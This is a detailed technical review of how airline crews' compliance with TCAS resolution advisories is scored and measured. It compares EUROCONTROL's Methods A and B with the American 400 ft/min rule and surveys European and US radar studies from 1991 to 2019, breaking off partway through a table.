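Access is the larger obstacle, because airlines collect these data on the understanding that they are for improving safety, not punishing pilots. If a crew has not filed a report, often only a designated gatekeeper may contact them. IATA removes identifying details from its shared database, Flight Data eXchange. The database gathered 2,434 RA events between January 2017 and October 2021, but the charts in the guidance show only how often RAs occurred and at what altitudes, not how crews responded. IATA announced on its web page about mid-air collisions that it would add compliance indicators for participating airlines in 2025.

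Most published compliance rates come from radar, which covers every operator in an area, including those that would not volunteer their recordings. However, analysts usually cannot ask the crew to explain their response. Olszta and Olson report that the American programme removes the aircraft's transponder address and the day of the month during processing to protect the privacy of pilots, controllers and operators.

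### Method A: fixed thresholds

IATA/EUROCONTROL set out two scoring methods and let users choose between them. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed range for each RA. The compliant range runs from 300 ft/min short of the green arc on the pilot's display to 200 ft/min beyond it. For a Climb RA, the green arc covers 1,500 to 2,000 ft/min, so vertical speeds from 1,201 to 2,200 ft/min count as compliance.

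The table gives the thresholds for the main RAs in feet per minute, with descent as a negative number.

| RA | Followed | Not followed (too weak) | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 1,201 to 2,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Below 0 | Above 2,200 |
| Descend | −2,200 to −1,201 | −1,200 to 0 | Above 0 | Below −2,200 |
| Level Off, to stop a climb | −500 to 300 | 301 to 500 | Above 500 | Below −500 |
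| Level Off, to stop a descent | −300 to 500 | −500 to −301 | Below −500 | Above 500 |
| Increase Climb | 2,201 to 3,200 | 1,000 to 2,200 | Below 1,000 | Above 3,200 |
| Increase Descent | −3,200 to −2,201 | −2,200 to −1,000 | Above −1,000 | Below −3,200 |

Reversal RAs have the same thresholds as ordinary Climb and Descend RAs. For a Maintain Vertical Speed RA, the crew may fall short of the required speed by 20% or exceed it by 40%. A Monitor Vertical Speed RA has only two possible scores, followed and opposite, because it never requires a change.

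The calculation doesn't account for the aircraft's initial vertical speed or the time since the RA, so the analyst has to decide when to take the measurement. Michalski and Drozdowski excluded RAs that lasted less than 8 seconds, because crews might not have had a chance to respond, and took their first measurement at 8 seconds. A standard pilot in level flight needs 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 ft/min, so they repeated the measurement at 12 and 16 seconds to see whether crews reached it later.

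Each later measurement covers fewer RAs. Of the 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds, 1,004 lasted at least 12 seconds and 813 lasted at least 16. Climb RAs ended sooner than most, and their number fell from 148 to 91 and then to 42. The compliance rate can therefore change between 8 and 16 seconds both because some crews reached the required speed in that time and because many of the shorter RAs were no longer counted.

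Fixed thresholds are easy to apply, but even a perfect response cannot meet some of them within 8 seconds. By then the standard pilot has manoeuvred for 3 seconds and changed the vertical speed by 1,448 ft/min. An aircraft climbing at 2,500 ft/min when it receives a Level Off RA is therefore still climbing at 1,052 ft/min, which Method A classes as opposite. The same happens to any aircraft climbing or descending at more than about 1,950 ft/min when it receives a Level Off RA. It can also happen after a rate reversal. For example, an aircraft descending at 1,500 ft/min when it receives a Climb RA is still descending at 52 ft/min after 8 seconds of the standard response.

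The "too weak" range covers 1,200 ft/min after a Climb RA but only 200 ft/min after a Level Off RA, so a crew that is slow to level off passes almost directly from "followed" to "opposite". In this method, "opposite" describes the aircraft's direction of movement when it is measured, and the crew may have been correcting that movement for several seconds.

Method A can also miss errors by crews who first move the wrong way and correct themselves within seconds, because the aircraft may be within the "followed" range by the time of the measurement. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend that airlines search their flight data separately for these initial errors.

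### Method B: what a standard pilot could have achieved

EUROCONTROL's first results, published in October 2020, used only Method A. Experts objected that this method did not account for how much the crew had to change their vertical speed. Michalski and Drozdowski added Method B in the February 2021 edition. It compares each crew with a standard pilot who starts from the same vertical speed.

For an RA that requires upward movement, the calculation begins with the achievable vertical speed:

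achievable speed = initial speed + acceleration × (time since the RA − delay)

For an initial RA, the delay is 5 seconds and the acceleration is 0.25 g, or 482.61 ft/min per second. The achievable change in vertical speed is therefore 1,448 ft/min at 8 seconds and 3,378 ft/min at 12 seconds. Until the delay has passed, the achievable vertical speed is the initial vertical speed.

The standard pilot stops accelerating on reaching the required speed, so the target is whichever of the two speeds is lower, minus a tolerance:

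target = the lower of the achievable speed and the required speed − 300 ft/min

The required speed is 1,500 ft/min for a Climb RA and zero for a Level Off RA. The tolerance allows for noise in the radar data, the altitude steps and the lag in the tracking software. For an RA that requires downward movement, the analyst instead subtracts the acceleration, takes the higher of the two speeds and adds 300 ft/min.

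IATA/EUROCONTROL then apply the following tests in order. They are for upward RAs, and the first one that fits determines the score.

| Score | Vertical speed at the time of measurement |
|---|---|
| Excessive | More than 200 ft/min above the top of the green arc |
| Following | Above the target |
| Weak response | Not above the target, but more than 300 ft/min above the initial speed |
| No response | Within 300 ft/min of the initial speed |
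| Opposite | More than 300 ft/min below the initial speed |

Method B, like Method A, counts a response as excessive above 2,200 ft/min for a Climb RA and above 500 ft/min for a Level Off RA. Its lower categories are new and separate crews that began to respond but did too little from crews that did nothing, whereas Method A can put both under "not followed". In Method B, "opposite" means that the crew changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. If an aircraft is descending at 1,500 ft/min when it receives a Climb RA and continues at that rate, the response is "opposite" under Method A and "no response" under Method B.

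These changes can affect the results considerably. In EUROCONTROL's year of radar data, the compliance rate at 8 seconds was 38% under Method A and 55% under Method B.

Method B is the better test of whether a crew did what TCAS assumed, but it depends more on accurate timing. At 0.25 g, the 300 ft/min tolerance corresponds to only 0.6 seconds of manoeuvring, while the start of the RA is uncertain by up to 4 seconds, so the score for a single crew can be wrong. Some of these errors will cancel across hundreds of encounters, but if the estimated start is consistently late, crews will look more compliant on average than they were.

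Measuring later also allows slower reactions to count as compliance. With a measurement at 8 seconds, a crew in level flight must have begun a normal 0.25 g pull within about 5.6 seconds of a Climb RA to count as following it. With a measurement at 12 seconds, a crew that began the pull 9.4 seconds after the RA also counts, although its delay was nearly twice the standard delay.

EUROCONTROL offers Method B as a free online tool for airlines and air traffic services to assess individual events. According to SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025), the tool handles TCAS II versions 7.0 and 7.1 and ACAS Xa, but only encounters with a single threat. The user enters the type of RA, the vertical speed when it began and the vertical speed at up to three later times. An earlier spreadsheet version scored events under both methods, but the online tool omits Method A because Method B is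 "more sophisticated and nuanced".

The tool accepts only measurement times in whole seconds, starting at 6 seconds after the RA. Until 5.6 seconds, a crew that had done nothing would count as following the RA, because the standard pilot does nothing for the first 5 seconds and the tolerance covers another 0.6 seconds. Even at 6 seconds, an aircraft that was level before a Climb RA needs to climb at only 183 ft/min to count as following, which is well within the noise of radar data. A measurement at 8 seconds or later is more informative.

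For subsequent RAs, the tool uses the corresponding values from the standard pilot model. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA pilot compliance online assessment tool User guide* explains that timing restarts when the RA changes. If the crew hears "Clear of conflict" and then receives another RA, the new RA counts as initial, even if the same aircraft caused it. Michalski and Drozdowski used Method B only for initial RAs, so their results for subsequent RAs come only from Method A.

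### The American rule

Londner and Moss, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used a much simpler test, also used in earlier American work. They counted a crew as compliant if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 ft/min in the right direction within 15 seconds of the RA. They applied this test only to initial Climb and Descend RAs.

The data came from a network of 21 radars that had recorded more than 550,000 RA encounters since 2008. When both aircraft received an RA, the network stored a separate record for each crew. Londner and Moss excluded military and formation flights, encounters with a reversal RA, and encounters that lasted no more than two radar messages (about 10 seconds). They also excluded all data from one long-range radar in Colorado, which takes about 10 seconds to complete a rotation, and removed duplicates where radar coverage overlapped. This left 80,955 encounters,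 a far larger sample than EUROCONTROL's.

The required 400 ft/min is just over a quarter of the 1,500 ft/min that TCAS instructs the crew to reach. This threshold is a reasonable test of whether the crew responded at all, because a sustained climb would probably show up within 15 seconds even in coarse altitude data, but it does not measure whether the response was adequate. A crew in level flight could wait 14 seconds, begin a normal pull and still be counted as compliant. In some low-altitude encounters, the two aircraft would by then be almost at their closest point of approach (CPA).

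The American rule has no category for weak or excessive responses. After a Climb RA, a crew complies whether it climbs at 500 or 3,000 ft/min, and fails if it stays level or descends. An American compliance rate is therefore closer to the share of crews who moved noticeably in the right direction, and the nearest European equivalent would combine Method B's "following", "weak response" and "excessive" categories. This match is loose because compliance under the American rule depends on the aircraft's actual vertical speed, whereas a weak response under Method B only requires a change in it. For example, a crew that slows a descent from 2,000 to 1,000 ft/min after a Climb RA is counted as a weak response under Method B but does not comply under the American rule.

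### Two manoeuvres, three rules

Two invented examples show how much the scores can differ. In the first, a level aircraft receives a Climb RA and is climbing at 600 ft/min 8 seconds later. In the second, an aircraft climbing at 2,100 ft/min receives a Level Off RA and is still climbing at 900 ft/min 8 seconds later.

| | Climb RA: 0 to 600 ft/min | Level Off RA: 2,100 to 900 ft/min |
|---|---|---|
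| Method A | Not followed, too weak (below 1,201) | Opposite (above 500) |
| Method B target | Above 1,148 ft/min | Below 952 ft/min |
| Method B | Weak response | Following |
| American rule | Compliant (above 400) | Not counted |

The crew with the Climb RA achieved less than half of what a standard pilot would have achieved. This is too little under Methods A and B and counts as compliance only under the American rule. If many crews respond this way, an American study will report higher compliance than a European one even though the pilots behave identically.

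The crew with the Level Off RA has reduced its climb by 1,200 ft/min, to 900 ft/min. A standard pilot would have reduced it by 1,448 ft/min, to 652 ft/min. Under Method B, the crew complies because the tolerance allows any climb rate below 952 ft/min. Under Method A, the crew falls into the worst category because the aircraft is still climbing at more than 500 ft/min. Under the American rule, the encounter is excluded, which matters because Level Off RAs made up 65% of EUROCONTROL's sample.

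Method B's score for this crew depends on when the RA began. If TCAS issued it 3 seconds before the first radar message, the crew has had 11 seconds to respond, not 8. A standard pilot would already have levelled off, so the target becomes 300 ft/min and the same 900 ft/min now counts as a weak response. Method A scores the response as "opposite" in either case.

All three rules can also count a crew that did nothing as following the RA. If an aircraft is already climbing at 1,300 ft/min when it receives a Climb RA, it is within 300 ft/min of the required climb rate, so the crew can leave the controls alone and still count as following under Methods A and B. Under the American rule, an unchanged climb of 400 ft/min is enough. Counting these crews is reasonable if the aim is to check whether the aircraft was on a safe path, but it overstates how many pilots reacted.

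Many crews could have been scored as "following" without acting. In Michalski and Drozdowski's sample, 73 of the 148 Climb RAs went to aircraft already climbing at more than 100 ft/min, and 78 of the 122 Descend RAs went to aircraft already descending at more than that rate. These counts are only an upper limit on such cases, because the breakdown does not show how many of the aircraft were already within 300 ft/min of the required speed.

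## What European monitoring found

EUROCONTROL's main study of pilot compliance covers a year of radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. Overall compliance at 8 seconds was 38% under Method A and 55% under Method B. Crews followed Level Off RAs roughly twice as often as Climb and Descend RAs, for which the combined rates were only 24% under Method A and 31% under Method B.

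### The recordings

EUROCONTROL includes RAs that crews do not follow among the five main operational risks in European air traffic management. Michalski and Drozdowski set out to measure how often this happens and left the reasons to later research. The February 2022 edition of their study added detail on flights with TCAS set to give no RAs, but no new compliance data.

According to Drozdowski (2021), in *Selected Statistical and Performance Data in Core European Airspace*, the recordings came from three sources, each covering 365 consecutive days, with nine months of overlap. Together they ran from May of one year to July of the next, at normal traffic levels before the COVID-19 pandemic, so they cannot be later than July 2019. A compliance rate cited as "EUROCONTROL 2022" therefore describes how crews responded more than two years earlier.

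The data cover over nine million flight hours and more than a million encounters in which two aircraft came near each other, usually not close enough to trigger an RA. At least one aircraft received an RA in 1,084 encounters, and both did in 172 of these, for a total of 1,256 initial RAs, or about one per 7,200 flight hours. Michalski and Drozdowski removed corrupted messages and RAs shorter than 8 seconds, which left 1,176 RAs. They could score 1,032 of these.

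*TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (Drozdowski, 2020) originally presented results for 1,184 RAs. A later check for duplicates removed eight, but the overall Method A rate stayed at 38%. The international federations of pilots and controllers repeated the 38% figure in a joint appeal, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, so the lower figure circulated without the higher one.

### Followed RAs by type

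The table shows how many crews were following each type of initial RA after 8 seconds.

| RA | Number | Followed, Method A | Followed, Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 33 (22.3%) | 44 (29.7%) |
| Descend | 122 | 31 (25.4%) | 41 (33.6%) |
| Level Off, to stop a descent | 353 | 147 (41.6%) | 228 (64.6%) |
| Level Off, to stop a climb | 406 | 177 (43.6%) | 248 (61.1%) |
| Maintain Vertical Speed | 3 | 3 | Not scored |
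| Total | 1,032 | 391 of 1,032 (37.9%) | 561 of 1,029 (54.5%) |

With so few Climb and Descend RAs, chance could move either rate by seven or eight percentage points, so the small difference between them means little. The difference between these rates and the Level Off rate is much too large to be due to chance.

Under Method B, 173 more crews count as following their RAs than under Method A, and 152 of them had received a Level Off RA. In the Level Off encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski examined more closely, the aircraft were climbing or descending at more than 2,100 ft/min on average when the RA began. Even a standard pilot could not level off from that rate within 8 seconds, and only Method B allows for this.

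The choice of method makes much less difference for Climb and Descend RAs, because most crews missed both targets. The low compliance with these RAs is therefore not just a result of Method A's rigid thresholds. The radar's late detection of RAs is also unlikely to explain it, because late detection biases the results in the crews' favour.

### Why the mix of RAs matters

Level Off RAs made up 65% of the whole sample but 74% of the RAs that Method B could score, so the overall rate of 55% mainly reflects how crews respond to Level Off RAs.

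Most of these RAs also require something the crew already intends to do. Typically, an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned level while another aircraft flies at the next level, 1,000 ft beyond. The crew can follow the RA by levelling off earlier than planned. In some cases the crew may already have begun the planned level-off, which radar cannot distinguish from a response to the RA. A Climb or Descend RA more often requires the crew to leave its assigned level or stop an approach, so it is a better test of whether the crew will act on TCAS alone.

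The mix of RAs varies from year to year. EVAIR, EUROCONTROL's voluntary incident-reporting scheme, also collects RA messages from radar. In the radar data in *EVAIR Safety Bulletin N°13*, 40% of RAs in 2011 were Climb or Descend RAs and 39% were "Adjust vertical speed" RAs, the predecessor of Level Off. In 2013 the shares were 24% and 43%, and the second figure included the newer Level Off RAs.

These shifts could change the overall compliance rate even if crews behaved the same way. If crews complied with each type of RA at the rate Michalski and Drozdowski found using Method B, overall compliance would be about 47% for the 2011 mix and about 52% for the 2013 mix, compared with 55% in their own sample. Comparisons between years or regions therefore need separate rates for each type of RA.

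### Checking the totals

Michalski and Drozdowski's summary table for Method B covers only 894 RAs, of which crews followed 492, or 55.0%. It includes all the Climb and Descend RAs but only 624 of the 759 Level Off RAs. Its two Level Off counts, 282 and 342, equal the numbers of Level Off RAs that lasted at least 16 seconds. The table therefore seems to omit the shorter ones, although it presents results at 8 and 12 seconds.

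Another table in the study, which divides the RAs by the aircraft's vertical movement, includes the missing 135. In that table, crews followed 561 of 1,029 RAs (54.5%). The breakdowns by country of registration and by type of operation each add up to the same totals, so this count is probably correct.

The omission hardly changes the overall rate because crews followed 69 (51%) of the 135 missing RAs. It changes the rate more for Level Off RAs that stop a descent, which is 69% in the shorter table and 65% in the full data. For those that stop a climb, the rates are 62% and 61%.

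Two statements in the study's text also differ from its tables. Michalski and Drozdowski write in their summary that crews complied in a third of encounters in the worst cases, but the Method A compliance rate for Climb RAs was 22%. They conclude that compliance with Climb and Descend RAs never exceeded 33%, but the Method B rate for Descend RAs was 33.6%.

The 144 Monitor Vertical Speed RAs that could not be scored leave a larger uncertainty. Crews follow these RAs by continuing as before, and EUROCONTROL's earlier study *TCAS II performance in European TMAs* (2009) found no crew that manoeuvred into the forbidden range. If no crew did so here, the aircraft had an acceptable vertical speed after 45% of all RAs under Method A and about 60% under Method B. These higher figures would describe the aircraft's flight path rather than the crews' reactions.

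### Three terminal areas, 2007–2008

The 2009 study covered three major terminal areas, the controlled airspace around large airports. Researchers collected three months of radar data there between November 2007 and March 2008, when European aircraft used TCAS version 7.0. In about 140,000 flight hours, they identified 191 valid RAs, or one every 730 hours. RAs were about ten times as frequent as in Michalski and Drozdowski's data, which also include the long, mostly uneventful cruise phase.

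EUROCONTROL scored only 46 of these RAs, all Climb or Descend. It left out the "Adjust vertical speed" RAs because an apparent change of vertical speed could come from imprecise altitude data. Crews complied with 27 of the 46, or 59%.

The 59% is nearly twice the 31% that Michalski and Drozdowski found for the same types of RA under Method B, but this doesn't show that crews became worse, because the studies may have counted compliance differently. The 2009 study states no vertical-speed threshold and contrasts "compliant responses" with "non responses", so a crew that climbed too weakly may have counted as compliant. If Method B counted every response in the right direction, however weak or strong, its rate for Climb and Descend RAs would be 73%, so the 59% lies between the strict and lenient readings of the later data.

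The small sample adds another 14 percentage points of uncertainty in each direction. The traffic also differed. Two thirds of the RAs in the terminal areas occurred below 5,000 ft, many against light aircraft flying beneath the controlled airspace, and 60% involved an aircraft without TCAS. In Michalski and Drozdowski's data, only 43 of the 1,084 encounters involved an aircraft with an older type of transponder, which cannot support TCAS II.

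The season also affects the mix of traffic. The 2009 study used data from winter, when fewer light aircraft fly. EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Safety Bulletin N°12* reports about 120 RA events a month in the summer of 2013, while the bulletin for the whole year reports about 90 a month.

The 2009 study's breakdown by RA type contains an error. It gives compliance as 38% for Climb RAs and 50% for Descend RAs, but the overall rate of 59% cannot be higher than both. The figures fit if they are the shares of crews that did not comply. For instance, 13 of 34 Climb RAs and 6 of 12 Descend RAs would give both percentages and the correct total of 19 non-compliant crews. Neither figure is reliable as a compliance rate.

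### The EVAIR results for 2011

EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Safety Bulletin N°9* reported a much higher figure. Software analysed RA messages from 13 radars in 2011. If an RA stayed the same for at least two radar sweeps, or about 10 seconds, the software checked whether the aircraft achieved the required vertical speed. In these cases, 75% of crews followed the RA, 8% exceeded the required vertical speed, 10% responded too slowly or too weakly, and 7% moved the wrong way. The bulletin's text puts adequate responses at 85%, but the first two categories add up to 83%.

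The 75% compliance rate excludes 540 RAs, or 42% of the total, that changed within 10 seconds. Crews followed only 31% of those. They had little time to respond to some of them, since the TCAS logic allows crews 5 seconds to begin manoeuvring. Including both groups lowers the overall rate to about 57%, close to Michalski and Drozdowski's Method B result. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two studies selected and scored RAs differently.

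Several of these differences would raise the 2011 rate. The EVAIR figures cover all types of RA, including Monitor Vertical Speed, which crews can follow by doing nothing. These made up 17% of RAs that year. If crews followed all of them, the overall rate of 75% means they followed about 70% of the other RAs.

Whether a response counts as compliant also depends on the TCAS version. A crew that slowed its climb from 2,500 to 900 ft/min could satisfy some of version 7.0's "Adjust vertical speed" RAs but not a Level Off RA. In the other direction, the EVAIR sample includes military training and transport flights, although EUROCONTROL expected most of them to be among the short RAs.

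50SKYSHADES's *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, an undated press report about EUROCONTROL data on some 800 incidents, gives a similar rate. A quarter of the crews responded incorrectly, rising to 36% for follow-up RAs. The article does not explain how responses were scored, so it adds little beyond suggesting that EUROCONTROL obtained correct-response rates near 75% more than once.

EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Bulletin No 22*, which covers 2015 to 2019, lists sections on reported RAs and the types of instruction, but none on responses measured by radar. The EVAIR results therefore have a gap and cannot show whether compliance rose or fell before Michalski and Drozdowski's study.

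The table brings the radar results together.

| Period and airspace | RAs scored | Test | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2007–2008, three terminal areas | 46 Climb and Descend | Complied or did not respond, no stated threshold | 59% |
| 2011, 13 radars | About 750 of all types, unchanged for 10 s | Achieved the required vertical speed | 75% |
| 2011, 13 radars | 540 that changed within 10 s | Achieved the required vertical speed | 31% |
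| One year, ending by July 2019, core Europe | 1,032 initial RAs | Method A at 8 s | 38% |
| Same recordings | 1,029 initial RAs | Method B at 8 s | 55% |
| Same recordings | 270 Climb and Descend | Method A at 8 s | 24% |
| Same recordings | 270 Climb and Descend | Method B at 8 s | 31% |

### What pilots report

Pilots' own reports of their responses are more favourable. EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries in 2017. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, their answers indicated that crews did not follow 15% of RAs.

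Part of the difference probably comes from what pilots count as following an RA. A pilot who climbed too gently may well remember having complied. Under Method B, only about 10% of crews made no detectable response or moved further in the wrong direction. That figure is closer to the survey result than the 45% who missed the target in total. The survey is therefore better evidence of how often pilots knowingly disregard an RA than of how accurately they fly one.

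The EVAIR bulletin for 2013 states that crews followed the vast majority of the RAs they reported. However, EUROCONTROL warns that some of these voluntary incident reports rely on the perceptions and memories of pilots and controllers, and it recommends automatic recordings as the guide to typical performance.

Michalski and Drozdowski suggested using onboard recordings, which are not generally available, to find out whether Method A or Method B gives the better assessment.

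### Flights with no RAs to follow

A compliance rate includes only crews that received an RA. It leaves out aircraft whose TCAS could not issue one because the crew had selected the wrong mode or the equipment was not working.

Pilots can set TCAS to a "TA-only" mode, in which it still alerts them to nearby traffic but issues no RAs. This is appropriate after some failures, such as the loss of an engine, when the aircraft may be unable to perform the required manoeuvre. Crews also use it briefly on parallel approaches to avoid unwanted RAs against an aircraft they are keeping in sight.

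Michalski and Drozdowski examined 14 days of their recordings, covering 122,068 airline flights, to see how often aircraft flew in TA-only mode at other times. They could identify the mode because an aircraft's transponder reports the TCAS setting to the radar. They ignored any use of the mode below about 10,000 ft or for less than 5 minutes, which excluded the parallel approaches. That left 696 flights, or 0.6%, that had used it.

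These flights spent 192 hours in TA-only mode in total, an average of about 17 minutes each and less than 0.1% of all flight hours in the sample. The share of flights affected is therefore larger than the share of flying time without RAs at these altitudes. The time spent in TA-only mode at lower altitudes is unknown.

Michalski and Drozdowski believed that most of these cases were crew mistakes. This fits the finding that 291 of the 414 aircraft involved appeared on only one day. A few appeared on as many as 10 days, which suggests a technical fault or an incorrect transponder message. The mistake is easy to miss because the cockpit display still shows the surrounding traffic, whereas it shows none when TCAS is on standby.

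TCAS was not operating on another 1,715 flights, or 1.4%, including those where it had failed, was switched off or was not installed. Their crews received neither TAs nor RAs. Again, Michalski and Drozdowski counted only cases that lasted more than 5 minutes.

Some of these flights were legal, because European rules generally allow an aircraft to fly with a failed TCAS for up to 10 days, although Germany allows only 3. In the sample, 126 aircraft reported no working TCAS on at least 5 of the 14 days, including 14 that did so every day. The data do not separate failed equipment from missing equipment, so they cannot show how many operators exceeded the limit. Controllers do not normally compensate for the missing protection, since SKYbrary advises them to treat aircraft the same with or without TCAS, unless local rules differ.

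Together, the two problems affected about 2% of airline flights. If they occur independently, about 4% of encounters between two airliners would involve at least one aircraft that could not receive an RA for some or all of its flight. The other aircraft's TCAS can still issue an RA if the first aircraft's transponder works, but the two systems cannot coordinate their manoeuvres. Unfollowed RAs are much more common, since even under Method B, 45% of crews that received a scorable RA were not following it correctly after 8 seconds.

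## What American monitoring found

The United States began monitoring RAs from the ground in 1991, shortly after airlines started to fly with TCAS. Around Boston in 2005, only 13% of responses to Climb RAs were as prompt and full as the TCAS logic assumes. Across the country between 2008 and 2016, 56% of crews responded to their Climb and Descend RAs. The national figure doesn't contradict the Boston one, because it counts any clear movement in the right direction as a response.

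### Dallas/Fort Worth, 1991

As airlines installed TCAS in large numbers, several airports reported more RAs than expected, some of which could contradict controllers' clearances. The FAA Technical Center therefore converted a radio test set into a monitor that could collect RA messages near a busy airport. *Data Link Test and Analysis System/TCAS Monitor User's Guide* (Van Dongen and Wapelhorst, 1991) describes the monitor as a scaled-down ground radar. Its fixed antenna covered a wedge of sky about 35 degrees wide, out to roughly 35 miles. Because the antenna did not rotate, the monitor could interrogate an aircraft every second during an RA, several times as often as a rotating radar, but it could not measure the aircraft's bearing.

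Wapelhorst and Van Dongen (1992), in *Test Results of Initial Installation of DATAS/TCAS Monitor*, report that the monitor at Dallas/Fort Worth followed about 40,000 flights between 18 April and 18 June 1991 and recorded 119 RA encounters. The engineers pointed its antenna toward the area southeast of the airport, where controllers remembered most RAs occurring. Arriving aircraft crossed that area at 11,000 ft or above, and departing aircraft at 10,000 ft or below.

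They judged the crews' responses in 97 of these encounters by comparing each aircraft's altitude with its RA. A crew "responded" if the aircraft changed its vertical movement in the right direction, however slightly. A crew was "already complying" if the aircraft's movement satisfied the RA from the start. A crew "ignored" the RA if it lasted at least 5 seconds and the aircraft's path contradicted it. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they give for each group of flights.

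| Flights | RAs | Responded | Already complying | Ignored | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 65 | 13 (20%) | 14 (22%) | 31 (48%) | 7 (11%) |
| Departures | 21 | 12 (57%) | 3 (14%) | 4 (19%) | 2 (10%) |
| Arrivals at nearby airports | 11 | 0 | 2 (18%) | 8 (73%) | 1 (9%) |
| All | 97 | 25 (26%) | 19 (20%) | 43 (44%) | 10 (10%) |

The counts are not exact, because elsewhere in the report Wapelhorst and Van Dongen mention only 24 arrivals that ignored an RA and 10 that were already complying.

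The good result for departures may have little to do with TCAS. Departing crews normally levelled off at 10,000 ft, and many received an RA about traffic above them just as they levelled off. Wapelhorst and Van Dongen could not distinguish these planned level-offs from real responses, so they counted them all as responses.

The poor result for arrivals also has an innocent explanation in many cases. All but one of the 24 crews were flying level before their descent. Typically, an aircraft level at 11,000 ft received a Climb RA because a departure was climbing quickly towards 10,000 ft, and TCAS could not take into account that the departure would level off there. The crew stayed at its usual altitude throughout, and the RA weakened. Version 7.0 later changed the logic for such encounters. This explanation fits the crews approaching nearby airports less well. One of them kept descending through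 five successive advisories, which began with a 2,000 ft/min limit on its descent rate and ended with an instruction to climb.

TCAS specialists at the same centre scored the data independently and judged compliance to be worse. They found that 12% of crews followed the RA and 55% ignored it, while in 32% of cases it had no effect because the aircraft was already flying as the RA required. They counted a crew as ignoring an RA that later changed if the crew disregarded its first part. Their percentages fit a total of 105 RAs, so they probably included a few that Wapelhorst and Van Dongen left out.

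The difference is larger if the comparison covers only crews that needed to change something. Wapelhorst and Van Dongen's figures imply that 37% of those crews responded, and the specialists' figures imply 18%, although both teams worked in the same building and from the same recordings.

Some crews also seem to have switched TCAS off or to TA-only mode. In 15 of the 97 encounters, the aircraft reported one of these settings during or after the RA. Five of these reports lasted for a single 5-second scan and may have been glitches. The other ten aircraft did not return to full TCAS operation while the monitor was tracking them. Nearly half of the 15 crews had ignored the RA. Wapelhorst and Van Dongen suspected that nuisance alarms were partly to blame, since some advisories changed after a second or two and each change sounded another alert.

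These results cover one part of one airport, which the engineers chose because it had so many RAs. The software was also older than any version still in use. The results are more useful as an early demonstration of the scoring problem than as a guide to how crews respond today.

### Boston, 2005–2006

MIT Lincoln Laboratory had used a radar at Lexington, Massachusetts, to study collision avoidance around Boston since the 1970s. After the Überlingen collision, the FAA asked the laboratory to look for encounters in which TCAS should have reversed an RA but did not. Because such encounters often begin when a crew maneuvers against its RA, the laboratory also measured pilots' responses to RAs.

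Between June 2005 and January 2006, the radar recorded 1,725 RAs in about 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. Kuchar and Drumm published the responses to the Climb RAs:

| Response to a Climb RA | Share |
|---|---|
| Began within 5 seconds and reached 1,500 ft/min | 13% |
| Right direction, but slower or weaker than TCAS assumed | 63% |
| Opposite direction | 24% |

The number of Climb RAs was not reported. If they made up a quarter of the total, as they later did nationally, there were about 430, and chance could move the 13% by about three percentage points either way.

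The measurement of delay adds more uncertainty. Delay was defined as the time an aircraft took to change its vertical speed by 400 ft/min. At 0.25 g that change takes 0.8 seconds, so a crew that began its manoeuvre exactly 5 seconds after the RA would have a measured delay of 5.8 seconds and miss the limit. But the radar updated only about every 5 seconds, so if timing started with the first RA message, measured delays could be up to 5 seconds too short. Because these errors work in opposite directions, the 13% is best read as "a small minority".

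There is also no separate category for crews that did nothing. The three shares add up to 100%, so any aircraft that kept its vertical speed must be among the partial or opposite responses. An aircraft that continued a gentle climb could count as a weak response, and one that continued its descent could count as an opposite one, so it is uncertain how many of the 24% actively manoeuvred the wrong way.

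Kuchar and Drumm's main caveat is that a crew with the other aircraft in sight might reasonably disregard an RA or even move against it. In good weather, American controllers often let pilots keep their own distance from traffic they can see. At Boston's Logan Airport, for example, many RAs occurred on the parallel approaches to runways 4L and 4R, where crews had accepted responsibility for avoiding each other. They believe visual contact explains some of the opposite responses, but the radar could not show how many. They also warn that manoeuvring against an RA for any reason can lead to the kind of vertical chase that happened at Überlingen.

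### The national programme

In 2008, the FAA started the TCAS Operational Performance Assessment (TOPA), which collects RA messages from radars that controllers already use. The FAA planned 21 monitoring sites in 18 terminal areas. The radar network is called the TCAS RA Monitoring System (TRAMS), and Lincoln Laboratory processes the recordings.

The first large analysis, Olson and Olszta's *TCAS Operational Performance Assessment in the U.S. National Airspace* (2010), covered more than 15,000 RAs from April to September 2009 in five major terminal areas. It found no significant fault in the TCAS logic, but crews' compliance with Climb and Descend RAs fell short of what the design assumed. It concluded that pilot training and the design of future systems must account for this. According to Londner and Moss, who later used the same test of 400 ft/min within 15 seconds, compliance was 41% for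 Climb RAs and 59% for Descend RAs.

Most of the RAs occurred below 5,000 ft and involved light aircraft. These encounters were common because the American rules for cruising altitudes allow spacing inside the TCAS alert threshold. Aircraft on instrument flight plans generally fly at whole thousands of feet, and those under visual flight rules fly 500 ft higher or lower. In a further study of 36,689 RAs from 2008 and 2009, Olszta and Olson found that about two thirds involved this spacing and another 7% involved aircraft levelling off 1,000 ft apart.

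These figures do not show that two thirds of the unfollowed Climb and Descend RAs were unnecessary. Most encounters with normal spacing produced RAs that required little or no change, such as Monitor Vertical Speed. Olszta and Olson also classified each encounter by the separation at its closest point, which depended partly on how the crew responded. If a crew followed a Climb RA away from an aircraft 500 ft below, the final separation would be more than 500 ft and the encounter could fall outside the normal group.

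By June 2012, the TOPA database held more than 135,000 RAs. In a briefing, Gallo and Tillotson told pilots that crews often did not respond to Climb and Descend RAs, probably in many cases because they could see the other aircraft, but gave no overall response rate. According to the briefing, business jets received 40% of the RAs in the database, major airlines 31% and regional airlines 27%, so an American compliance rate covers business jet crews as well as airline crews.

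### Eighty thousand encounters

Londner and Moss analyzed 80,955 encounters recorded between 2008 and 2016, the largest sample with a published compliance rate. Overall, 56% of crews passed the 400 ft/min test.

With so many encounters, chance could move this rate by less than half a percentage point. The rate depends much more on which encounters the sample includes, as the results with and without approaches to parallel runways show.

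| Encounters | Share of sample | Climb RAs followed | Descend RAs followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
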